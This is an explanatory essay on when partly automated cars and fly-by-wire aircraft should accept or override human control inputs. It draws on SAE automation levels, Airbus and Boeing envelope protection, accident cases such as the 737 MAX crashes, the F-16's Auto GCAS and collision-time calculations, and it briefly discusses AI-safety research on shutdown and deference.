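# Should a Car Override Its Driver? Handoff of Control and the Machine's Trust in Human Input

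## What a handoff is and why the machine may doubt the driver

A partly automated car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for long stretches, but in most of these cars a person eventually has to take back the controls. A handoff is the transfer of control between machine and driver, in either direction. It often starts with a takeover request, the machine's signal that the driver must resume driving. The car's sensors and computers can keep running after the driver takes over, predicting where the driver's steering and pedal inputs will lead, and occasionally they predict a crash. The car's designers must decide in advance whether it will then carry out the input, resist it or refuse it.

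A car is doing 120 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when it issues a takeover request, and the driver turns the wheel sharply to the left. In case A, the machine has detected another car coming up in the left lane, but the driver, who looked up from a phone a second ago, hasn't seen it. If the machine obeys, the two cars collide. In case B, the left lane is empty, and the driver is steering round a strip of truck tyre on the road ahead that the sensors have missed. The machine should obey, because staying in the lane would take the car into the debris.

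The steering wheel moves the same way in both cases, so the machine has to rely on what its sensors detect in the left lane, how often those sensors miss things, and whatever it can estimate about the driver. Case B is difficult because the machine hasn't detected the tyre. Its data show a clear road and a driver swerving out of the lane for no apparent reason, and a panicking or half-awake driver would produce the same data. A harder version of the case includes both the tyre and the other car, with the driver aware only of the tyre and the machine only of the car. Braking hard in the lane may then be better than either obeying the driver or simply holding course.

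Drivers' reports suggest that both cases are plausible. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who own cars with advanced driver assistance. One had watched his car swerve around a deer, but also drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that his car would avoid only objects that looked like traffic cones. A third thought his car extended his senses, for instance by detecting pedestrians he could not see as he pulled out of a driveway. The interviews rely on recollection, three quarters of them were with Tesla drivers, and the researchers obtained vehicle logs from only one participant. They do not show how often either case occurs.

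### Who should be driving

How much a car may rely on its driver depends on the type of automation. The usual terms come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts automated features into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which levels 2 to 4 matter here. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the standard's terms and how the people who use them understand them.

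At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and deals with anything it mishandles. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road-safety regulator, describes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as congested traffic on certain motorways. The person in the driver's seat may stop monitoring but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, and the person is a passenger. The car may still alert the passenger and offer the controls, but SAE International does not count this as a request to intervene because safe operation does not depend on the passenger's response.

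That difference affects what a car can do when it doubts the driver. A Level 4 car can keep driving or stop. A Level 3 car has asked the driver to take over because it is about to reach the limit of what it can handle or because something has failed, so its other options may be poor. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint ISO and SAE International edition of the standard, gives stopping in the lane as an example of what the car might do if the user does not take over. Stopping in the lane on a fast road can also be dangerous.

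The levels describe roles. SAE International defines the Level 3 user as someone "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and receptive to requests, but no one has checked whether the person in the seat fits that definition. Under the joint edition, a driver who neglects to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The level therefore specifies who should be driving, but not whether that person is looking at the road, has understood the situation or can steer through it. For that, the machine needs a driver model, meaning an estimate of the driver's attention, intention and ability that it can use to predict and interpret inputs.

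Drivers can be wrong about the machine's role too. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite 2018 guidance in which NHTSA concedes that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to the average driver. Someone who confuses the two may wait for a warning that a Level 2 car is not guaranteed to give.

### How control changes hands

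Some handoffs are predictable. A car that can drive itself only on the motorway can detect from its map that the exit is coming and ask the driver early to take over. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to make more handoffs predictable. A planning program tests the car's intended actions in a simplified simulation of the road ahead, looking for situations that the car could not reliably handle. If it finds one, it first searches for another course of action that would avoid the handoff. If it finds none, the car warns the driver well before the critical point, whereas a conventional system would only beep on reaching it. The paper also outlines a simulator experiment comparing a beep alone with a beep plus an early request, a later explanation, or both. The experiment was only a proposal, so the paper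 doesn't show how much the extra notice helps.

In an emergency handoff, the driver gets little or no notice. Several of the drivers whom Perry and Ammari interviewed described this, mostly in cars they were meant to be supervising all along. One said that when roadworks had wiped out the lane markings, her car would "just be like, nope, your turn." Another recalled back-country roads with right-angle bends, where the system dropped out if it could not detect what was round the corner. Such handoffs are bad for the driver because the system tends to drop out where the driving is hard, and a person who has been relying on it may not have been following the road closely enough to know what comes next. Researchers have used simulators to measure how long people need to recover and how well they drive in the meantime.

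Drivers start handoffs as well. One interviewee routinely took over at junctions where his car seemed to be taking the wrong road. Another was driving through a construction site where the painted line ran up against a concrete barrier and in places underneath it. The car followed the line, so he grabbed the wheel and steered away. This is close to case B, because the driver had recognized something about the road that the machine had not, and a car that resisted his steering would have been dangerous.

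Some handoffs are unintentional. One driver told Perry and Ammari that he rests his elbow on the armrest to keep steady pressure on the steering wheel, since the car uses that pressure to check that he is there. If something startles him, he grips the wheel, which ends the automation. "Oh, I didn't want it," he said of receiving control this way. He also taps the brake by reflex going into corners, which has the same effect. A second driver agreed that barely touching the pedal was enough.

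These accidents show how much even a simple car already interprets its driver's actions. It treats a little force on the wheel as a sign that the driver is present, and slightly more as a request for control. Neither reading reliably matches what the driver wants. If a flinch turns the automation off, there may be a moment before the driver notices when nobody is really driving. Engineers could require more force before the automation lets go, which would reduce the harm from flinches, but the man pulling away from the concrete barrier would then have needed more force too.

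### Two kinds of override and two kinds of error

In all these examples of driver override, the driver's input displaces the machine's control. Makers of Level 2 systems are expected to allow for this. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of roles, lists immediate disengagement at the driver's request among these systems' functions.

In a machine override, the machine reduces, replaces or blocks what the driver is doing, for example by cutting engine power while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. Whether a car can do this has little to do with its automation level. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control out of its classification (or at Level 0) because they step in only for a moment. A car with no self-driving features can therefore override its driver, while one with an elaborate Level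 2 system might yield to every touch of the wheel.

When a machine does have the power to refuse, a single input can turn out in four ways.

| | The machine accepts the input | The machine refuses the input |
|---|---|---|
| **The driver's input was right** | Correct acceptance: the car steers round the debris in case B | Mistaken refusal: the car holds its lane and hits the debris |
| **The driver's input was wrong** | Mistaken acceptance: the car steers into the other car in case A | Correct refusal: the car stays out of the occupied lane |

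An input is "right" here if carrying it out does less harm than whatever the machine would do instead, given everything that is actually on the road, including what neither the driver nor the machine has noticed. Whether an input is right therefore depends partly on how good the machine's alternative is. In case A, blocking the turn prevents a collision, but if the machine then lets the car roll on towards the hazard that prompted the takeover request, rather than braking smoothly, the result might be no better than the collision.

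Any fixed rule for when a car should refuse its driver trades mistaken refusals against mistaken acceptances. A car that never refuses will accept every input it should have refused. If it instead refuses whenever its sensors disagree with the driver, it will make few mistaken acceptances but many mistaken refusals. Better sensors or a better driver model can reduce both errors at once, but changing the threshold alone cannot. Aircraft designers faced the same choice decades ago, and the major manufacturers chose differently.

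Complaints are a poor guide to how often a car refuses wrongly, because drivers may also complain about correct refusals. After a mistaken refusal, the car is wrecked and the driver can truthfully say "I was steering away from it". When the refusal is correct, the crash that would have justified it never happens, so the driver only feels the wheel resist and may be annoyed.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

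Suppose the car in case A obeys its driver and hits the car in the left lane. Asking who was "in charge" combines questions about authority, ability and responsibility. Authority concerns whose input prevails when driver and machine disagree. Ability is the capacity to perceive the situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out in the time available, so a skilled driver with half a second may have less of it than a novice with ten seconds. Responsibility lies with whoever has to answer for the outcome.

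It seems fair not to hold people responsible for something they had neither the authority nor the ability to control, and sensible not to give them authority well beyond their ability. A handoff makes both principles harder to follow. Authority can pass to the driver as soon as they touch a pedal, and responsibility tends to follow it. The driver's ability returns more slowly, as they look up, find the mirrors and work out what the traffic is doing. For some seconds, the driver may have the final say but less information about the road than the car has.

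Mukherjee and colleagues argue that Level 2 drivers are permanently in something like this position, because they remain legally and morally responsible for the car but lack the stable information, training and control they would need to manage it. Their argument is conceptual, based on other people's studies, and does not measure how often the mismatch causes harm. It also does not lead directly to machine override as the remedy. A car that blocks its driver's steering takes authority away from the driver. If the driver keeps all the responsibility, he or she must answer for a decision that he or she was physically fighting. Repairing the mismatch would require whoever moves the authority to move some of the responsibility too.

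The car has to judge a particular turn of the wheel, so a rule that gives authority to the better driver is less helpful than it sounds. The machine has the better information in case A and the person has it in case B, yet the same person and machine could meet both situations on one trip. A general record of safe driving, for either the person or the machine, is only evidence about who is likelier to be right.

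### How the question entered AI safety

Researchers concerned with much more powerful machines have studied the same problem. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set out 29 lines of technical research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They use self-driving cars to illustrate a point about the off switch, though they did not think the cars of the time posed any such risk.

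Critch and Krueger treat handoff as the general case of shutdown because, they reason, people usually want a system that is shutting down to pass control safely to humans or to another machine. A chess program can simply stop exerting control over its surroundings, but if a car at speed or an aircraft did the same, it could kill the people inside. As a working test, they suggest that a shutdown is safe if it leaves things in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. By that standard, a car that asks the driver to take over and then does nothing more has failed to shut down safely if the driver cannot cope with what comes next. They add that a method that works between one car and one driver may not work for, say, an automated air traffic control system, where several people would have to coordinate as they took charge.

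The same pages quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales" and do not work together easily. He thought this difficulty arose whichever was faster. In a car the machine is faster, so an emergency handoff passes control to the slower party just when time is short. At 120 km/h the car travels about 33 metres for every second the driver spends working out what is happening.

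Critch and Krueger list deference to humans as a separate research direction. A deferential system leaves certain decisions to people, possibly even when it is the better judge of what is right or of what those people will later prefer. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a doctor who is confident that a patient should have an anaesthetic and expects the patient to say no, but must ask anyway. The comparison only partly fits a car. The patient has time to think and is deciding about their own body, whereas the driver in case A has about a second and is steering towards somebody else.

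They also warn that too much deference could be catastrophic, and imagine an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and shuts it down because a single person told it to. Case A is similar on a small scale, since one person's instruction puts other people at risk. They leave the right balance to be found by experiment, and note theoretical work which found that strict obedience to commands reduces performance.

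## Hard and soft limits in aircraft

In the 1980s and 1990s, airliner designers had to decide whether a computer should be able to refuse a pilot's commands. In older airliners, according to the aviation magazine Airways, the pilot's yoke and pedals worked the movable surfaces on the wings and tail through cables, rods and hydraulics. Pilots could move those surfaces even in ways that would stall the aircraft or overstress its frame. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical linkage with electrical signals. Computers process the pilot's control movements and then signal the actuators that drive the surfaces.

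A computer in that position can alter the command to correct for turbulence, trim the aircraft, or keep it inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it is controllable and structurally safe. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed with any amount of force on the normal controls. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, so the aircraft warns the pilot and resists, but the pilot can still exceed them with enough force.

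### The Airbus A320's hard limits

The A320 came out in 1988. Airbus lists limits on its load factor, bank, angle of attack, pitch and speed.

The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls the nose up. The A320's computers limit it to 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls. The structure has a 50% safety margin above that limit, so it should survive about 3.8 g.

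The bank limit of about 67 degrees is consistent with the load limit. An aircraft turning at constant height needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle. This is 2 g at 60 degrees and just over 2.5 g at 67, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with it up to a critical angle, beyond which the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, by Niedermeier and Lambregts, explains how Airbus prevents this. When the angle gets too high, the software makes each position of the pilot's sidestick correspond to an angle of attack. Holding the stick fully back then produces the largest angle the system allows, generally a little below the angle of greatest lift.

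All of these limits depend on working computers and good data. Airbus says they keep working after any single system failure, but some or all of them may be lost after certain multiple failures. The aircraft then drops from "normal law", its ordinary control mode, to "alternate law", which keeps only some protections, or to "direct law", which keeps none. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly and the pilot has to trim by hand. The last resort is a basic mechanical backup for holding the aircraft steady while the crew resets its systems. Crews can also select a lower law, but not by pulling harder on the stick or pressing one button.

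### The Boeing 777's soft limits

The software in the Boeing 777, first delivered in 1995, does not trim the aircraft below a minimum speed. To fly any slower, the pilot has to keep pulling on the column, which gets heavier still close to the stall. Similarly, the pilot has to keep pushing on the column to fly too fast. If the aircraft banks too steeply, the control wheel turns back against the pilot's hands. Lights and sounds accompany these forces, but a determined pilot can overcome all of them, and a single guarded switch gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft.

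The two companies' views of pilots do not fully explain the difference. Niedermeier and Lambregts trace part of it to a choice about how the aircraft should behave when the pilot lets go. In simplified form, an Airbus pilot's stick commands the quantity

C* = Δn + (V₀/g) q

where Δn is the change in load factor, q is the rate at which the nose rises or falls, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V₀ is a fixed speed that sets the balance between the two terms. Once the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft roughly holds its flight path, but its airspeed can drift. Boeing's version subtracts a term for speed:

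C*U = C* − K (V − V_ref)

Here V is the airspeed, V_ref is the speed the pilot has selected with the trim switches, and K sets how strongly the aircraft returns to that speed. US certification rules require an aircraft to go back towards its trimmed speed when the pilot lets go of the controls. The 777 does this, but the Airbus design does not, so Airbus satisfied the intent of the rule by adding protections at the edges of the speed range. Some of the Airbus limits therefore compensate for the lack of this conventional behaviour.

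### Would a pilot ever need more than 2.5 g?

Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter pilot who became head of engineering at Airbus, led the effort to give the A320 its full set of limits. Airbus argued that the limits gave pilots more freedom in an emergency. Very few airline pilots have ever felt 2.5 g, so a pilot dodging another aircraft would probably hold back for fear of damaging the plane or losing control. In an A320, the pilot can slam the stick to its stop, and the plane will maneuver as hard as the limits allow.

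Aviation Today presented that case through John Lauber, head of an Airbus safety office, and the objections through Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association union. Lauber started from the deadliest kinds of accident, loss of control and flying a working aircraft into the ground. If an Airbus pilot facing a hillside pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches to the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Lauber claimed that the aircraft loses less height this way than it would if the pilot flew the manoeuvre by hand, and that a difference of about 100 feet often determines whether people survive.

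In January 2009, an A320 lost both engines to a bird strike, and its captain ditched in the Hudson River. The aircraft's stall protection let him hold the stick fully back over the last 150 feet without risk of stalling, but it also kept the aircraft below the maximum angle of attack it could otherwise have reached.

Rogers replied that too much load may damage an aircraft, but its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". A pilot about to hit a mountain would accept bent wings to avoid it, but the A320 does not allow that choice. Rogers proposed a switch on the sidestick that would raise the load limit by half a g at the first press and another half at the second, to a maximum of 3.5 g. Other manufacturers already provided similar overrides. On the Douglas MD-90, the pilot could push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust, and on the Embraer EMB-145, one button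 on the yoke disabled the device that pushes the nose down before a stall.

Rogers's argument holds only when the aircraft is flying fast. A wing's maximum load factor is roughly (V/V_s)², where V_s is the stalling speed in level flight, so the wing cannot reach 2.5 g below about 1.6 times that speed. At a typical landing approach speed of 1.3 times V_s, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, and permission to pull 3 g would be useless. This is close to Lauber's objection that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". He also said that Airbus had no data on which to base a procedure for the switch or training in its use. At higher speeds the wing can produce the extra load, but Lauber answered that the Airbus design keeps aircraft out of situations that call for it. He conceded that its designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

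Both sides cite the dive of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP over the Pacific in 1985. The crew had shut down one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the aircraft straight with more and more aileron until it could apply no more and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which a 2.5 g limit would have prevented. The pull tore off parts of the tail, but the crew landed at San Francisco.

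Lauber thought an Airbus would never have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed before the upset. A gentler pull might also have worked. An aircraft leaving a vertical dive at a constant speed V and load factor n loses a height of (V²/g) ln(n/(n−1)). At 200 metres per second, that's about 2,100 metres at 2.5 g and 900 metres at 5 g. The crew regained control at about 9,000 feet, or 2,700 metres, so they had room to lose the extra 1,200 metres. A real aircraft would probably have gained speed during the longer pull-out, so the calculation underestimates the height needed at 2.5 g, but the case is still weaker evidence for Rogers than it first appears.

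Pilots can also break an aircraft that was in no danger. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300, an older type without these protections, crashed after the pilot's excessive rudder inputs broke off its tail fin. Whether a limit on control inputs saves lives overall depends on how often pilots are right to exceed it, and neither company could learn that from a few famous flights.

### What the accident record can settle

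Airbus states that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but it gives no method or comparison group for the figure. Newer aircraft also have newer engines, instruments and warning systems. The airlines that buy them may train their crews better and fly to better-equipped airports, and training in recovery from stalls and upsets may have improved over the same decades. Envelope protection may therefore account for most of the fall or only part of it.

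Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. If fly-by-wire aircraft had made a tenth of the flights and were just as prone to stalling as the rest, the chance that none of the 27 accidents would involve one would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. If they had made a fifth of the flights, it would be about 0.2%. Luck is thus a poor explanation if their share was roughly that large, but the calculation cannot separate the effect of the protections from that of the aircraft's age or the crews' quality.

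Shortly after those statistics came out, two fly-by-wire Airbuses stalled and crashed while their protection was not working because of sensor faults. A fair comparison has to count these crashes, even though the protection could not act, because an airline that buys the protection also gets its failures.

These figures are weak evidence on whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft that now have flight envelope protection, so even a fall in accidents caused entirely by protection would not favour hard limits. A better test would compare Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft of similar age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes. Fatal accidents in such aircraft are so rare that even this comparison might be inconclusive.

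### Three ways for protection to fail

In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth, Australia, when it twice pitched sharply downwards without a command from the crew. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, whose findings Niedermeier and Lambregts summarise, one of the aircraft's data units had sent out spikes in the angle-of-attack signal. The software failed to flag them as invalid, and the stall protection responded although the aircraft was not stalling. The vertical load reached −0.8 g, enough to throw anyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which this design limitation had affected the flight path. That rate was within the limit that certification rules set for a hazardous event.

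Soft limits don't solve the problem of bad data of this kind. In 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing north-west of Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after a second accelerometer failed and the software resumed using one that had failed earlier. The 777's pilots had more authority to overrule a protection than a Qantas crew had, but here the error was in the flight control system's basic measurements. Niedermeier and Lambregts add that pilots could hardly have identified the source of the problem during the event.

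Air France flight 447 shows the opposite failure, in which the protection disappeared. Ice blocked the airspeed probes of an A330 over the Atlantic in June 2009. Without valid speeds, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft dropped to alternate law, with no angle-of-attack protection. The co-pilot held the nose up for long periods, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded, but the crew did not act on it. The automatic trim meanwhile followed the nose-up commands until the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, reached its nose-up stop. It stayed there until the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone aboard.

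In normal law, stall protection would have limited the same sustained pull. The crew lost that protection in confused conditions, when they most needed it. The display announced the change of law, but Niedermeier and Lambregts conclude that the pilots did not fully understand what protection they had lost. They attribute this partly to stress, and note that airline pilots generally do not perform well when the required procedure suddenly changes.

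A few months earlier, an A320 on an acceptance flight had crashed near Perpignan, France, because of a weakness in the voting among its sensors. The crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that its stall protection worked. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen in place. Because those two agreed, the software rejected the third, which was correct, and the protection never activated. After the stall, the aircraft dropped to direct law with its stabiliser trimmed fully nose-up. The crew were used to automatic trim and never adjusted the stabiliser by hand.

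The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 came from an automated system repeatedly overriding the pilots. The 737 still has mostly conventional controls, but Boeing had added MCAS, software that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots trimmed it back up, and after a pause MCAS pushed it down again. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

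On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing let MCAS bypass that interruption. Pilots could still cut off the electric trim with switches, but they first had to recognise the problem while other false warnings were going off, and Boeing had told them almost nothing about MCAS before the first crash. The company best known for letting pilots override limits had built a system they could override only after diagnosing it. GAMA (2023), an industry body for aircraft makers, reviewed the recommendations that followed. Its topics included manufacturers' assumptions about flight crews, pilots' response times, and which pilots count as representative in testing.

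### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, avoids much of the Airbus and Boeing dispute by not intervening until almost the last moment. Lockheed Martin developed it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and the Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. Hard manoeuvres in a fighter can make the pilot black out or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

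Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In one case, recorded on the cockpit display, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the system began the recovery. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added to it.

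*Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* (2007), published before the system entered service, puts activation within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return, and only if the pilot has done nothing. According to Aviation Today (2018), a conscious, oriented pilot would have reacted by then. The delay therefore partly replaces a driver model. The system does not have to examine the pilot's eyes or heartbeat, because a pilot's failure to pull up so close to the ground is already good evidence that something is wrong.

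Waiting also reduces nuisance interventions, which interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and fast, and one who repeatedly lost control to the system would probably switch it off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS manoeuvres later than a human pilot would, to interfere less with the mission. A late manoeuvre has to be aggressive to succeed, so *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a nuisance-free intervention as both timely and aggressive.

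The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the resulting requirements. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The rule about failed subsystems allows some crashes in order to avoid manoeuvres based on bad data. The 737 MAX lacked this safeguard when its one active sensor failed.

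AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the most recent in July 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* attributes the latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, to Tal Galor, chief executive of Lockheed Martin Israel, who announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) dates her announcement to 2 December 2026. The manufacturer has an interest in the count, but these saves are easier to believe than most safety claims, since an unconscious pilot diving at the ground has little other hope of surviving. Both counts leave out the times when the system pulled up and the pilot didn't need it to.

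The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans to put such a system on airliners in the near future.

### What carries over to cars

An airliner's envelope limits mostly concern the state of the aircraft itself, such as its speed, its angle to the air and the load on its wings, so engineers can work out safe values in advance. The nearest equivalents in a car are anti-lock brakes and stability control. Lauber compared Airbus's limits to an aircraft's anti-skid brakes, which take control from the pilot while they act but stop the aircraft better. Rogers replied that pilots still work those brakes with their feet and can switch the anti-skid off. Refusing a lane change is harder. In case A of the motorway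 example, the turn is dangerous only because a second car is coming up in the left lane, and measurements of the driver's own car would not reveal that.

Pilots also know much more about their machines than drivers do. They train on the type they fly and practise its failures, yet the crews at Perpignan and over the Atlantic did not adapt when the control law changed. In a 2010 study by the German Aerospace Center, pilots flew an A330 simulator through another aircraft's wake. Many made the disturbance worse with abrupt stick inputs, although the researchers had told them to expect a wake. A driver may never have felt a steering wheel resist before an emergency, and would be unlikely to use a separate override button of the kind Rogers wanted. Soft limits suit such a driver better because pushing harder needs no training, but drivers also push harder when they panic. Designers of steering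 systems therefore have to consider both deliberate and panicked inputs when they choose the resisting force.

Redundant sensors could, in principle, help in cars too. Three vanes that vote are better than the single sensor MCAS relied on, provided that the same ice does not freeze two of them. Car designers face a similar problem if fog or low sun affects several cameras at once. Their systems would also need a very low rate of false interventions, because there are so many cars. The Qantas fault occurred about once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. At that rate, ten million cars, each driven an hour a day, would have about 130 false interventions a year. Many of these would happen in traffic, with far less room to recover than the Qantas aircraft had at 37,000 feet.

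Height gives a crew time as well. The China Airlines crew had two minutes to recover. In 2000, turbulence triggered the angle-of-attack protection of an A340 over the North Atlantic, and its pilots made no stick input for 18 seconds while it climbed. They had not realised that the protection was active, and a slight push on the stick would have released it. A driver making an emergency swerve has perhaps a second or two. At 120 km/h, a car travels 50 metres in the 1.5 seconds that were enough for the F-16, and if it waits until its driver has clearly failed to react, it may no longer have room to brake. Late intervention still has the same advantage in a car, which is that it doesn't interfere with an attentive driver.

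That A340 climbed through the level of another airliner and came dangerously close to it. Such encounters are rare in the air but common on a motorway. Auto GCAS can work from a stored map because terrain doesn't move, and its pull-up usually leads into empty sky. AFRL has also developed a version that avoids other aircraft, but it relies on them to transmit their position, speed and altitude, and AFRL said that the lack of a suitable data link was holding it back. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that the collision avoidance system on airliners warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre. A car has to detect most of the traffic around it with its own sensors, and it has no escape route as reliably clear as the sky above an aircraft. Its closest equivalent to a pull-up is braking in its lane, but a lorry behind may then hit it.

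## How the machine judges that an input is dangerous

Before a car can refuse a turn of the wheel, its computers have to predict what the turn would lead to, given the road and the vehicles around it. In case A of the motorway example, the car first estimates the position and speed of everything its sensors detect, including the car coming up in the left lane. It then calculates the path the driver's steering would produce and predicts where the other car will be over the same few seconds. If the paths come close, it tests whether any manoeuvre could still prevent a collision.

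The car needs that last test because an input can make a crash certain some time before it happens. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. If the car accelerates, it won't hit anything for a few moments, but in that time it may become too late to brake.

Both predictions involve guesswork. The driver in case A has been turning the wheel for perhaps half a second. If he holds it there, the car leaves the road, but if he straightens it, he has made an ordinary lane change. Other vehicles are hard to predict too. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) simulated how people follow the vehicle ahead after taking over from an assistance system. When the simulation used the lead vehicle's recorded motion, its median error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. When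 it had to extrapolate that motion, the error rose to 1.84 metres, even though the driver model was the same.

### Time to collision

The simplest measure of danger is time to collision (TTC), which is the gap s to an object divided by the speed c at which the gap is closing:

TTC = s / c

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) has a time to collision (TTC) of two seconds when it is 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. Some designs use the inverse of TTC, which rises as the danger increases. For oncoming vehicles that cross the centre line, *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) sets a warning threshold of 0.3 per second and an emergency steering threshold of 0.5 per second, which correspond to TTCs of 3.3 and 2 seconds. If no steering path remains, the car brakes as hard as it can before the impact.

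The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, which is wrong as soon as someone brakes. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which TTC changes:

dTTC/dt = −1 + s b / c²

Here b is the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead. If the driver 50 metres from the obstacle brakes at 7 m/s², the car will stop about 5 metres short of it, but its TTC will at first keep falling, by 0.44 seconds every second. A machine that treated a falling TTC as proof of inadequate braking would overrule this driver unnecessarily.

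Falling TTC is also common in real traffic. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, TTC reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts resolved within five seconds.

### A swerve at 30 metres

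TTC also leaves out sideways movement, so its value is the same whether the driver is about to hit an obstacle or steer round it. The same car, closing on a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 8 m/s², that is about 39 metres.

A car with lateral acceleration a_y takes a time of √(2y/a_y) to move sideways by a distance y. If it has to move 2 metres to clear the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², this takes about 0.9 seconds, during which it travels 22 metres forward. Between 39 and 22 metres from the obstacle, the car can therefore still avoid a crash by steering, but not by braking.

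Suppose the driver swerves 30 metres from the obstacle. A machine that calculates only the effect of braking will conclude that a crash is certain and may classify the swerve as panic. If it holds the wheel straight and brakes fully, the car hits an obstacle that the swerve would have missed, at a speed of √(25² − 2 × 8 × 30), or about 12 m/s (43 km/h).

The size of this mistake depends on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and steering distance only in proportion to it. With these figures, the two distances are equal at about 14 m/s, or 52 km/h. Below that speed, braking remains possible for longer than steering, so a brake-only test is much less likely to misjudge a swerve in town than on a motorway.

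The calculation underestimates the distance both manoeuvres need, because it assumes a dry road and full acceleration from the first instant. Every tenth of a second of delay uses up another 2.5 metres. It also treats the swerve as finished once the car has moved 2 metres to the side, when the car is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s. Stopping that sideways motion takes another 0.9 seconds and another 2 metres. The whole manoeuvre therefore carries the car about 4 metres across, into the next lane, where there is another car in case A.

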